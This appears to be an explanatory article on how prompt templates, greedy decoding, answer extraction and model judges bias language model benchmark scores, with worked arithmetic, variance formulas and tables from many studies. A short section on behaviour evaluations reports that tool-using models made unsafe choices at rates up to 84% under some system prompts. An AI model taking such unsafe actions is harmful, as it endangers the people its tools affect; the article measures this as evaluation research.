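# Prompt choice and greedy decoding as sources of bias in language model evaluations, and how pilot studies reduce it

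## What a benchmark score depends on

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each fragment that could come next. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a question or task with a rule for marking the answer. Evaluators run a model on all the items and report the share it gets right, which developers, buyers and governments use to compare models. This score depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator words the questions and picks answers from the model's probabilities. Either choice can bias the score, making it consistently higher or lower than the quantity the evaluator meant to measure. Many evaluators settle both choices with a pilot, a trial on a small number of items before the main run. A pilot removes some of the bias but can also introduce new bias.

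### From prompt template to mark

GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, is a convenient example because each answer is a single number. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The question is how much she makes each day, and the answer is 18.

The model receives that question inside a *prompt template*, the fixed text that goes around every item. EvalScope's *GSM8K*, a documentation page for an evaluation tool, gives a template that puts four worked examples before the question. After the question, it tells the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a script can find easily. Software splits the whole text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, typically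 tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a decoding rule uses those scores to choose one. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the scoring and choosing repeat until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. A script then compares the number in the box with the correct answer, 18, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the mean of these marks over the 1,319 test items.

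The same model can get a different score on the same item in another evaluation tool. *Your First Task*, the lm-evaluation-harness tutorial on adding benchmarks, includes an example template for GSM8K that contains only "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:". The example settings cut the output off at the first blank line and require an exact match with the reference text. A model that solved the problem correctly but set out its working in paragraphs would be cut off before it gave its answer. If the reference were the bare number, a model that correctly answered "$18" would also be marked wrong.

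Extracting the answer from a model's output is harder than it looks. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), a model told to give a rating from 0 to 2 may write "two" or put the digit inside a sentence, and a script can misread either. The effect could be large with the models of a few years ago. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, report that relying on extraction scripts alone could shift results by more than 10% in many tasks. When a script can't judge the answer, the score also depends on who or what marks it. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives the example of AgentRewardBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the marking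 and GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model did.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and sampling

Suppose the model has got as far as writing "16 − 3 − 4 =" and must now choose the next token. Take three candidates, "9", "8" and "7", with invented raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the *softmax* function with a *temperature*:

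$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides every score before the exponential. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probability of "9" is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. At $T = 0.5$ the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "9" rises to 0.867. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of "9" approaches 1.

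| Temperature | "9" | "8" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0.000000002 |

Changing the temperature leaves the candidate tokens in the same order of probability, but it can change how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, depending on the decoding rule.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so here it gives "9" on every run. *Sampling* draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. At $T = 1$, a sampling model would write "9" in about two runs out of three and "8" in about one out of four. After writing "8", unless it corrected the error, it would go on to 8 × 2 = 16, box 16 and be marked wrong. *Top-p* sampling first keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities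 to sum to one. With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, "9" and "8" together reach 0.910, so "7" drops out and the remaining two get 0.731 and 0.269.

Evaluators often request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. The formula is undefined at that value because it would divide by zero, so software usually switches to a greedy or near-greedy rule, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Greedy decoding does not guarantee a correct answer. If "8" had scored highest in the example, the model would have taken the wrong path on every run. Choosing the most likely token at each step also may not produce the most likely complete answer. Fang and colleagues recommend temperature 0 together with a fixed seed, the starting value for the random number generator, but warn that details such as server scheduling can still cause small differences between runs.

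### The score as an estimate

A benchmark score, such as 80%, is an estimate of a quantity that statisticians call the *estimand*. Huang argues that a leaderboard row describes a whole configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, stopping rule, grader and budget. A claim about the model alone needs more evidence, such as runs of several models under several set-ups each. Huang also gives the example of two entries on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788. The first entry solved only two more tasks than the second, which is little evidence about which would do better on a different mix of tasks.

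NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names the two sides of that last distinction *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the items in the set, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Their point estimates can be similar, but the margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes *item sampling error*, the uncertainty that arises because the benchmark holds only some of the items it could have held. A difference between two models may therefore be clear on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

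The prompt raises the same difficulty. *Measured or Real?* (2026) writes a measurement of item $i$ as

$$\hat{\theta}_{i,s} = \theta_i^* + e_{i,s}$$

where $s$ is a *replicate*, one instance of whatever randomness the evaluator wants to average over, $\theta_i^*$ is the mean over all replicates, and $e_{i,s}$ is the noise. With deterministic scoring, a rerun of one prompt returns identical answers, so the paper takes prompt configurations as the replicates, each pairing one wording of the instructions with one order of the answer options. It follows that five greedy reruns of a single prompt amount to one replicate. They look like five, and an evaluator who computes a margin of error from them will get a reassuringly small one.

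Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark correctly on average over the prompts its users write. Evaluator A writes one prompt, decodes greedily, runs the benchmark five times and gets 78 every time. Evaluator B draws a new user prompt for each run, samples the answers, and gets 66, 73, 69, 74 and 68. *Variance* is the spread of results around their own mean. A's results have none, which means they also have no *run-to-run variance*, the spread that appears when the same model answers the same items again with the same prompt. But they have a bias of +8 points, which more runs would not reduce. B's results have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, but their mean is 70. The average squared distance from the true value is 64 for A and 9.2 for B, though someone who looked only at how well the runs agreed would trust A.

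### Three quantities an evaluator may want

A's score of 78 is biased only because the evaluation was meant to measure performance on users' prompts. If a product used A's tidy prompt, 78 would be the right score for that product. An evaluator might reasonably want to measure any of three quantities, and each requires handling prompts differently.

A benchmark score can measure a model's performance with the best prompt anyone can find. This suits tests of the limits of a model's abilities, such as tests for dangerous skills. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *State of What Art?* (2024) defines the corresponding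 measure as the maximum score over a set of instruction wordings, and advises developers to confirm the best-scoring wording on new items.

A benchmark score can also estimate performance over the prompts people actually write. *State of What Art?* uses the mean over wordings for this and argues that developers should report it as standard practice for new models. The mean can be far below the maximum. On a task of finding rhyming words, the older models Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but their means were only 0.17 and 0.15. A mean over machine-written paraphrases estimates what users would get only to the extent that the paraphrases resemble users' prompts, which an evaluator has to check. The same paper proposes a combined score, the maximum multiplied by one minus the gap between maximum and mean. For Falcon that is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. This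 score is useful for picking a model for a general chatbot, but it is harder to interpret than the maximum or the mean because it doesn't correspond to the performance any user gets.

The remaining quantity is performance in one fixed deployment, meaning a particular product with its own instructions, temperature and method of parsing the output. The only prompt that matters here is the deployed one, even if it is clumsy.

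In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores depend on the prompt. They ran six models at temperature 0 on seven benchmarks, using the plain baseline prompt from HELM, a public leaderboard, and four alternatives, some of which added step-by-step reasoning or worked examples. The table gives their GSM8K results for two of the models. The means are simple averages of the five scores, and five prompting methods at best loosely represent the variety of real users.

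| Quantity, in % correct | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five prompts | 90.7 | 84.2 |
| Mean of the five prompts | 87.3 | 82.4 |
| HELM's baseline prompt only | 81.1 | 84.0 |

For a product that uses the baseline prompt, 81.1 is the right figure for GPT-4o, and Gemini is the better choice by about three points. For an evaluator who wants each model's best, that same 81.1 is too low by 9.6 points, while Gemini's 84.0 is too low by only 0.2. The bias does not cancel when the evaluator compares the models, and the lead changes hands. (The 90.7 probably flatters GPT-4o slightly, as the highest of five noisy scores tends to.)

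Decoding matters in the same way. In the duck-egg example, greedy decoding gets the subtraction right every time. That result is accurate for a product that decodes greedily, but it overstates the performance of one that samples at temperature 1 and gets the subtraction wrong in a third of its runs. A deployment may also allow several tries. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, Huang finds that scores are 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when one success in four attempts is enough than with a single attempt. The four-attempt figure is closer to what a tool that retries until a test passes would achieve, while the single-attempt figure applies to a customer who asks once.

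### The order of decisions

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, starts with objectives and the choice of benchmark, then covers running the evaluation, then analysis and reporting. Within that sequence, decisions about prompts and decoding also follow an order, because each one limits the options for the next.

The target has to be chosen first because it determines which prompts to consider. A fixed deployment calls for a single prompt, the average user for a sample of real phrasings, and the best case for as wide a search as the budget allows. The target also largely determines the decoding settings, though Fang and colleagues note that not every interface offers every setting. They also recommend writing down what level of performance would be good enough before refining any prompts, so that it is clear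 when to stop.

A pilot makes sense only after that. It shows whether the template and extraction script work and provides evidence for choosing among the candidates. The International Network advises small runs before the full one and insists that any tuning use different items from those used for the final result. The tuning items are the *pilot set*, and the items kept for the final result are the *reporting set*.

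After the pilot, the evaluator freezes the prompt template, decoding settings, extraction script and planned analysis in writing before running the model on any reporting item. Changing any of these afterward makes the reporting set a second pilot set.

The report then states which of the three quantities the score estimates and gives the details needed to repeat the run, including the full template, the settings, the model version and the provider. Authors have often left out the last two. Laskar and colleagues cite a count covering 212 evaluation papers, of which about 91% shared their prompts, 53% shared their code, and only 29% gave the model version.

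## How much the wording of a prompt changes scores

The prompts that Aali and colleagues compared differed partly in how much help they gave the model, such as worked examples. Scores also change when a prompt asks for the same thing in different words, or with only the punctuation changed, which researchers call *prompt sensitivity*. Published estimates of it range from almost nothing to nearly 100 points, depending on the models, the kind of change and how researchers marked the answers.

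### Findings from 2023 to 2025

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of each task the same and varied only the layout: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and computed the *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of the LLaMA-2 models, and the largest spread was 76 points. The true spreads are probably larger because ten layouts can't cover the full range, although noise in the highest and lowest scores inflates the measured ones.

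They also counted how often a new layout reverses a comparison between models. In about 14% of cases, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B swapped places, each leading by at least 2 points under one of the two layouts. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. An evaluator who picked one layout and ran a proper significance test could therefore have published either conclusion.

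*State of What Art?* tests how models' scores and rankings change when a task's instructions are paraphrased. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the instructions and people checked the results, which left about 240 valid paraphrases per task on LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and about 175 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult ones. The paper ranks the models under each paraphrase and measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

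The T0pp example is extreme because the researchers chose to show the two paraphrases that disagreed most. They also tested each paraphrase on only 100 items, where a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so chance accounts for some of the reshuffling. But it doesn't account for all of it, since a statistical test found significant differences between paraphrases on 21 of 25 tasks.

*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, combined 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 option orders and 13 phrasings, with and without worked examples, to make 6,552 versions of every item. It tested five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the prompt, one of them, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on the same 100 items from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Worked examples reduced the range on most datasets, but it often still exceeded 20 points.

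### Brittlebench and MÖVE

Most of that evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and larger, better-trained models might be less sensitive to layout. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. It altered the text of eight benchmarks in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. Word-level changes add typos or split and merge words. Padding puts stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewrites the question. Model and human checks on samples found that 99.8% of the altered items kept all the information needed to answer.

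The table gives the average drop in accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks for five of the eight models. Each figure comes from the most harmful change in its group, so it is somewhat pessimistic.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
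| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the score of any model except GPT-5. This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine rewriting can standardise a question and make it easier, in which case human rewording would lower scores more. Typos lowered every model's score. An evaluator who tests only one clean template will miss this effect, so the score will overstate how well the model performs for users who make typos.

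Prompt changes also affect some models more than others. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even one between neighbours. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, measures how much the rankings differ. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94, and a jump from fourth place to first gives 0.66. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation produced correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 without worked examples, roughly equivalent to one or two swaps between neighbours. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks produced 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as the jump from fourth to first.

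Romanou and colleagues then ask how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from prompts and how much from items. If $Y$ is the mark (0 or 1), $D$ the item and $P$ the version of the prompt, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second is large when the same item goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes. Two models can have the same benchmark score of 50% but differ in both terms. If one model gets the same half of the items right under every prompt, its first term is 0.25 and its second is 0. If the other gets every item right under half of the prompts, its first term is 0 and its second is 0.25. In Brittlebench, the second term made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight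 models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. The second term is an upper limit on the effect of prompts, because each model answered each version only once and the term therefore includes ordinary run-to-run variance.

In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 of their 39 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual prompt with a role and some context, and a specific one that asks for four named sections. They scored each summary on three quality measures and averaged them. The typical model's score moved by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

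Individual models still moved by up to 7 places on the average score and up to 10 places on one of the three measures. Both results can hold because 15 models spread over 0.242 are about 0.017 apart on average, so a shift of 0.034 is enough to pass two of them, and scores are even closer together in the middle of the table. The top and bottom groups stayed the same under all three prompts. More detailed prompts also raised the average score, from 0.673 to 0.681 to 0.694, but a gain that all models share does not affect their order. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers. They tested only one task on one dataset, and other tasks may well be less sensitive because summarising leaves a model more freedom than most tasks do.

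### How a change of wording reaches the score

At least four mechanisms can make a model lose a mark after a harmless edit to the prompt, and only some of them relate to whether the model can solve the item.

A model's output can miss the required format, leaving no usable answer to mark. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, stops the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, produces a line break in its working before it gives an answer, so the benchmark recorded blank outputs. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) let the model finish and removed the working before marking, and its score rose by 85.9 points. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that none was meant to test whether a model follows a format. After they standardised prompts, decoding and marking, nine of the ten models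 moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

In other cases the model gives the answer but the extraction script fails to read it, for example because the prompt led the model to write it in bold. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the script could not read 47.4% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, but only 1.3% of those from Gemma-3-27B. Such differences can reverse a ranking. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on the multiple-choice test MMLU when a script marked the answers and lost when people did. On a test of Indian financial regulation in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), one reasoning model had 101 failures under strict marking, of which 8 remained after a review by other models.

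Extraction errors distort a ranking less when they affect all models about equally. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), better extraction of Korean answers left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions. The effect was uneven in an audit by Berriche and colleagues, where changing only the extraction rule moved the scores of eight of the ten models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

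On multiple-choice questions, models can show *answer-position preference*, a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question about what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini answered "A" when heat was option A, and still answered "A" after the researchers moved heat to B, C and D. A benchmark that presents the question in only one order would therefore mark the model right or wrong depending on where it placed heat.

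Larger models and reasoning models show the same weakness in milder form. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, usually moved scores by more than 5 points. Researchers disagree about whether models prefer certain option letters or certain positions. *GYROval* (2026), which surveys that dispute, reports that neither telling a model about the shuffling nor asking it to reason step by step removes the preference. According to the survey, the only remedy for models that return only text through a commercial interface is to run each item under several option orders. Position preference may also explain part of OLMo's range from 1% to 99%, since one of the option orders in DOVE always puts the right answer first.

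When a model has low confidence in its answer, any kind of edit to the prompt can change that answer. In the duck-egg example, the raw scores of "9" and "8" differ by 1. If a new template raises the score of "8" by 1.1 and leaves "9" alone, greedy decoding switches to the wrong digit. If the gap had been 4, the same increase would not have changed the answer. The radiator item was also close. In two of the three option orders that Phi-3-mini got wrong, heat had 44% of the probability and the option in position A had 56%.

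In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models with 12 prompts and found that the more probability a model gave to the right answer, the less its answers changed with the prompt. They measure sensitivity as the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different marks on the same item. If a model gets an item right under 6 of the 12 prompts, 36 of the 66 pairs of prompts disagree and the item scores 0.55. If it gets the item right under all but one, 11 pairs disagree and the item scores 0.17. A model's *PromptSensiScore* is its average over all items, and Zhuo and colleagues call a model robust when this average is below 0.1.

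Why should equivalent prompts change the raw scores at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of several small models, none with more than about 4 billion parameters. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts at some layer, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the correct next token $y$, then to a first approximation

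$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the answer's probability responds to small changes in the representation, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. In image classifiers, pictures of the same kind of object move closer together in the middle layers, but in Llama-3.2-3B the two prompts moved apart, from a distance near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. A large limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't prove that one happens, so Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. They also found that the template usually affects the raw scores more than the question does.

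Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how groups of words in an item jointly push a model towards the right answer. One item asked which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template reduced the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to about −0.06, and the model's answer went from right to wrong. In their case studies, most of the strong effects reversed, or at least doubled or halved, even when the final answer stayed the same, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model processed both prompts alike.

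Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models and found that wording affected scores less when models were larger or trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. The evidence on size is mixed. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.1 8B was much more sensitive than the 70B version, but Zhuo and colleagues saw little difference between Qwen1.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning helps only a little with surface noise. In Brittlebench, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss caused by word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

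### How much of it is crude scoring

If missed formats and failed extraction cause much of the effect, better marking should remove much of it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that it does. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding, and marked the answers in two ways. The crude method used a script or, for multiple choice, compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, which ignores what the model would actually write. The other method used a *model as judge*. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response meant the same thing as the reference answer.

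On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Results on the other benchmarks were less uniform. The table compares the two ways of marking on the same models wherever both were possible. It also includes a check in which people marked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates.

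| Benchmark | Rank correlation, crude scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH the crude method was already good, because the script simplifies expressions and checks whether two formulas are equivalent, and a judge added nothing. That supports the objection. On GPQA Diamond, however, the ranking of the four open models still changed a good deal from template to template with a judge, and human markers found that nearly half of the questions went from right to wrong or back. No improvement in marking can remove that. These are the hardest questions in the set, which is where low confidence would do the most damage. (With all seven models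 the GPQA correlation rises to 0.90, which is higher partly because the commercial models are much stronger than the small open ones and rarely trade places with them.)

The MATH row also shows that a ranking can stay the same while marks on individual questions change. About a third of the questions received different marks under different templates, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the total, and the scores were far enough apart for the models to keep their order.

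A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so the wording of that prompt could change scores too. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 different prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of that came from surface wording, since three prompts with the same structure and style of instruction differed by up to 20.1 points. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 almost always as the safest, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 84% of simulated resamples of the requests.

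Zhang's findings limit the argument of Hua and colleagues but don't overturn it. Hua's judge compared a response with a reference answer, while Zhang's had to decide whether a text was harmful without one. Most of the variation in Zhang's data was also in one contested category, requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where results varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. MÖVE's results also suggest that a judge's reliability depends on the task. When Dalerci and colleagues had three judge models check factual correctness, agreement reached the usual threshold for acceptable reliability (0.67) on question answering (0.68) but not on summaries (0.55). A judge is therefore a good remedy for clumsy answer extraction when the right answer is short and known. Hua and colleagues showed that replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini barely changed their ARC results, though they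 did not report varying the judge's prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

### Evaluations of behaviour

HarmBench measures what a model is willing to do rather than what it is able to do, and prompt effects mean something different in such tests. On a mathematics benchmark, a bad prompt hides an ability that the model has. A behaviour test usually has no hidden true answer. It measures how often the model refuses, complies or takes risks in a given situation, and a different prompt may describe a different situation.

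*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports how often six models with access to tools made safe choices under system prompts (standing instructions set by whoever deploys the model) that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. Claude's safe rate ranged from 74% to 95%, and GPT-5.2's from 16% to 73%. These system prompts ask for different things, so the range partly measures how well a model follows its deployer's instructions. Evaluators should therefore not treat GPT-5.2's 57-point range as noise or average over it. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves in a product that encourages tool use should report the 16%. A subtler change, giving only the goal in the request and leaving out the explicit instruction, had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2, of 10 points.

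Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes has no detectable effect on a model's behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things a model chooses to protect, such as an unframed watercolour or a spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. On 262 matched pairs of original and paraphrased prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. The researchers excluded every paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, so the result applies to careful rewrites and is only weak evidence about real requests, whose wording varies more. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) examines this wider variation in agents that use tools, since most earlier work looked only at the text models write.

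An evaluation can report a model's result under the best-case prompt, its average across prompts, or its result under a fixed deployment prompt. This choice matters even more for behaviour than for ability, because behaviour depends on the situation. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour wants the highest rate across plausible prompts, and the rate under one neutral prompt could be far lower, however carefully it is measured.

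### When wording matters most

Wording matters most when models are close in score. With ten layouts, the gap between the best and worst scores is typically about 3.1 standard deviations, so the median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points from layout alone. When a judge scored the answers, the four open models in Hua and colleagues' ARC results had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the weaker of two models comes out ahead, assuming that an evaluator picks one template at random, that its effects on the two models are independent, and that each model's scores follow a bell curve around its mean.

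| True gap between the models | Template effect of 2.4 points | Template effect of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 28% | 8% |
| 5 points | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 0.2% | practically 0 |

It is fair to assume that layout affects each model independently, since Sclar and colleagues found that layouts good for one model were often not good for another. The assumption is too pessimistic where a better prompt raises all models' scores together, as in MÖVE. Close scores are common on leaderboards, including those for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. On embedding leaderboards, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that tuning the prompt for one's own model could move it several places.

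Strict formats add a rarer but larger risk. Most models lose few points to an exact-match rule or a short output limit, but occasionally one loses 80. When a model scores far below comparable models, the evaluator should read a few dozen of its raw outputs before drawing conclusions about its ability.

Gains and losses from changing the prompt cancel out less on small benchmarks. PromptSensiScore estimates $f$, the share of items whose mark differs between two templates. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt and items are independent, the difference between the two total scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f/n}$ on a benchmark of $n$ items. At Zhuo and colleagues' threshold for robustness, $f = 0.1$, that is 3.2 percentage points on 100 items, 1 point on 1,000 and 0.3 on 10,000. A pilot set of 100 items will therefore show differences of several points between equally good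 prompts. This is one reason the ranking of candidate prompts can be unstable, a problem that *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) discusses.

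## What greedy decoding does to the variance of a score

Many evaluators use greedy decoding because it takes little compute and others can check the score. It should return the same answer every time, so one run per item is enough. On GSM8K's 1,319 test items, that means 1,319 answers, compared with 6,595 when sampling five answers per item. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared three models on 240 short arithmetic and variable-tracking problems, using one greedy run but four runs at each of three sampling temperatures. *SpecEval* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models understand code, used greedy decoding for all six of its models so that others could reproduce the results.

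These advantages concern only the noise from the model's random choices. Rerunning the same items says nothing about the item sampling error.

### The variance of a mean score

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a sampled answer to item $i$ is correct. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ items at random from a large population of similar items, samples $K$ answers to each, and averages all $nK$ marks.

Start with one item. Each mark is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and a mark of this kind has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variance is zero if the model always or never gets the item right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model is right half the time. Averaging $K$ independent marks divides the variance by $K$. The choice of item adds a second source of variation, because some items are easier than others and $p_i$ differs between them. By the law of total variance, which Romanou and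 colleagues used to separate items from prompts, the two parts add up. Averaging over $n$ independent items then divides the sum by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}$$

The bar means an average over items. The first term is the item sampling error, and the second is the run-to-run variance. Miller (2024) derives this result for language model benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) divides the variance in the same way. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding answers per item shrinks only the second.

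Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and the model has a 0.9 chance of getting each of 50 easy items right, a 0.6 chance on each of 30 medium ones and a 0.3 chance on each of 20 hard ones. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69, or 69 points. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.159. The average of $p_i^2$ is 0.531, so $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.531 − 0.69² = 0.0549.

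With one answer per item, the run-to-run standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.159/100}$, or 4.0 points, so rerunning the benchmark on the same model would often give scores of 65 or 73. The standard error for the wider population of items also includes the variance between items, which makes it $\sqrt{(0.0549 + 0.159)/100}$, or 4.6 points. The table gives the same two figures for other ways of allocating the calls.

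| Items | Answers per item | Calls | Run-to-run standard deviation | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |
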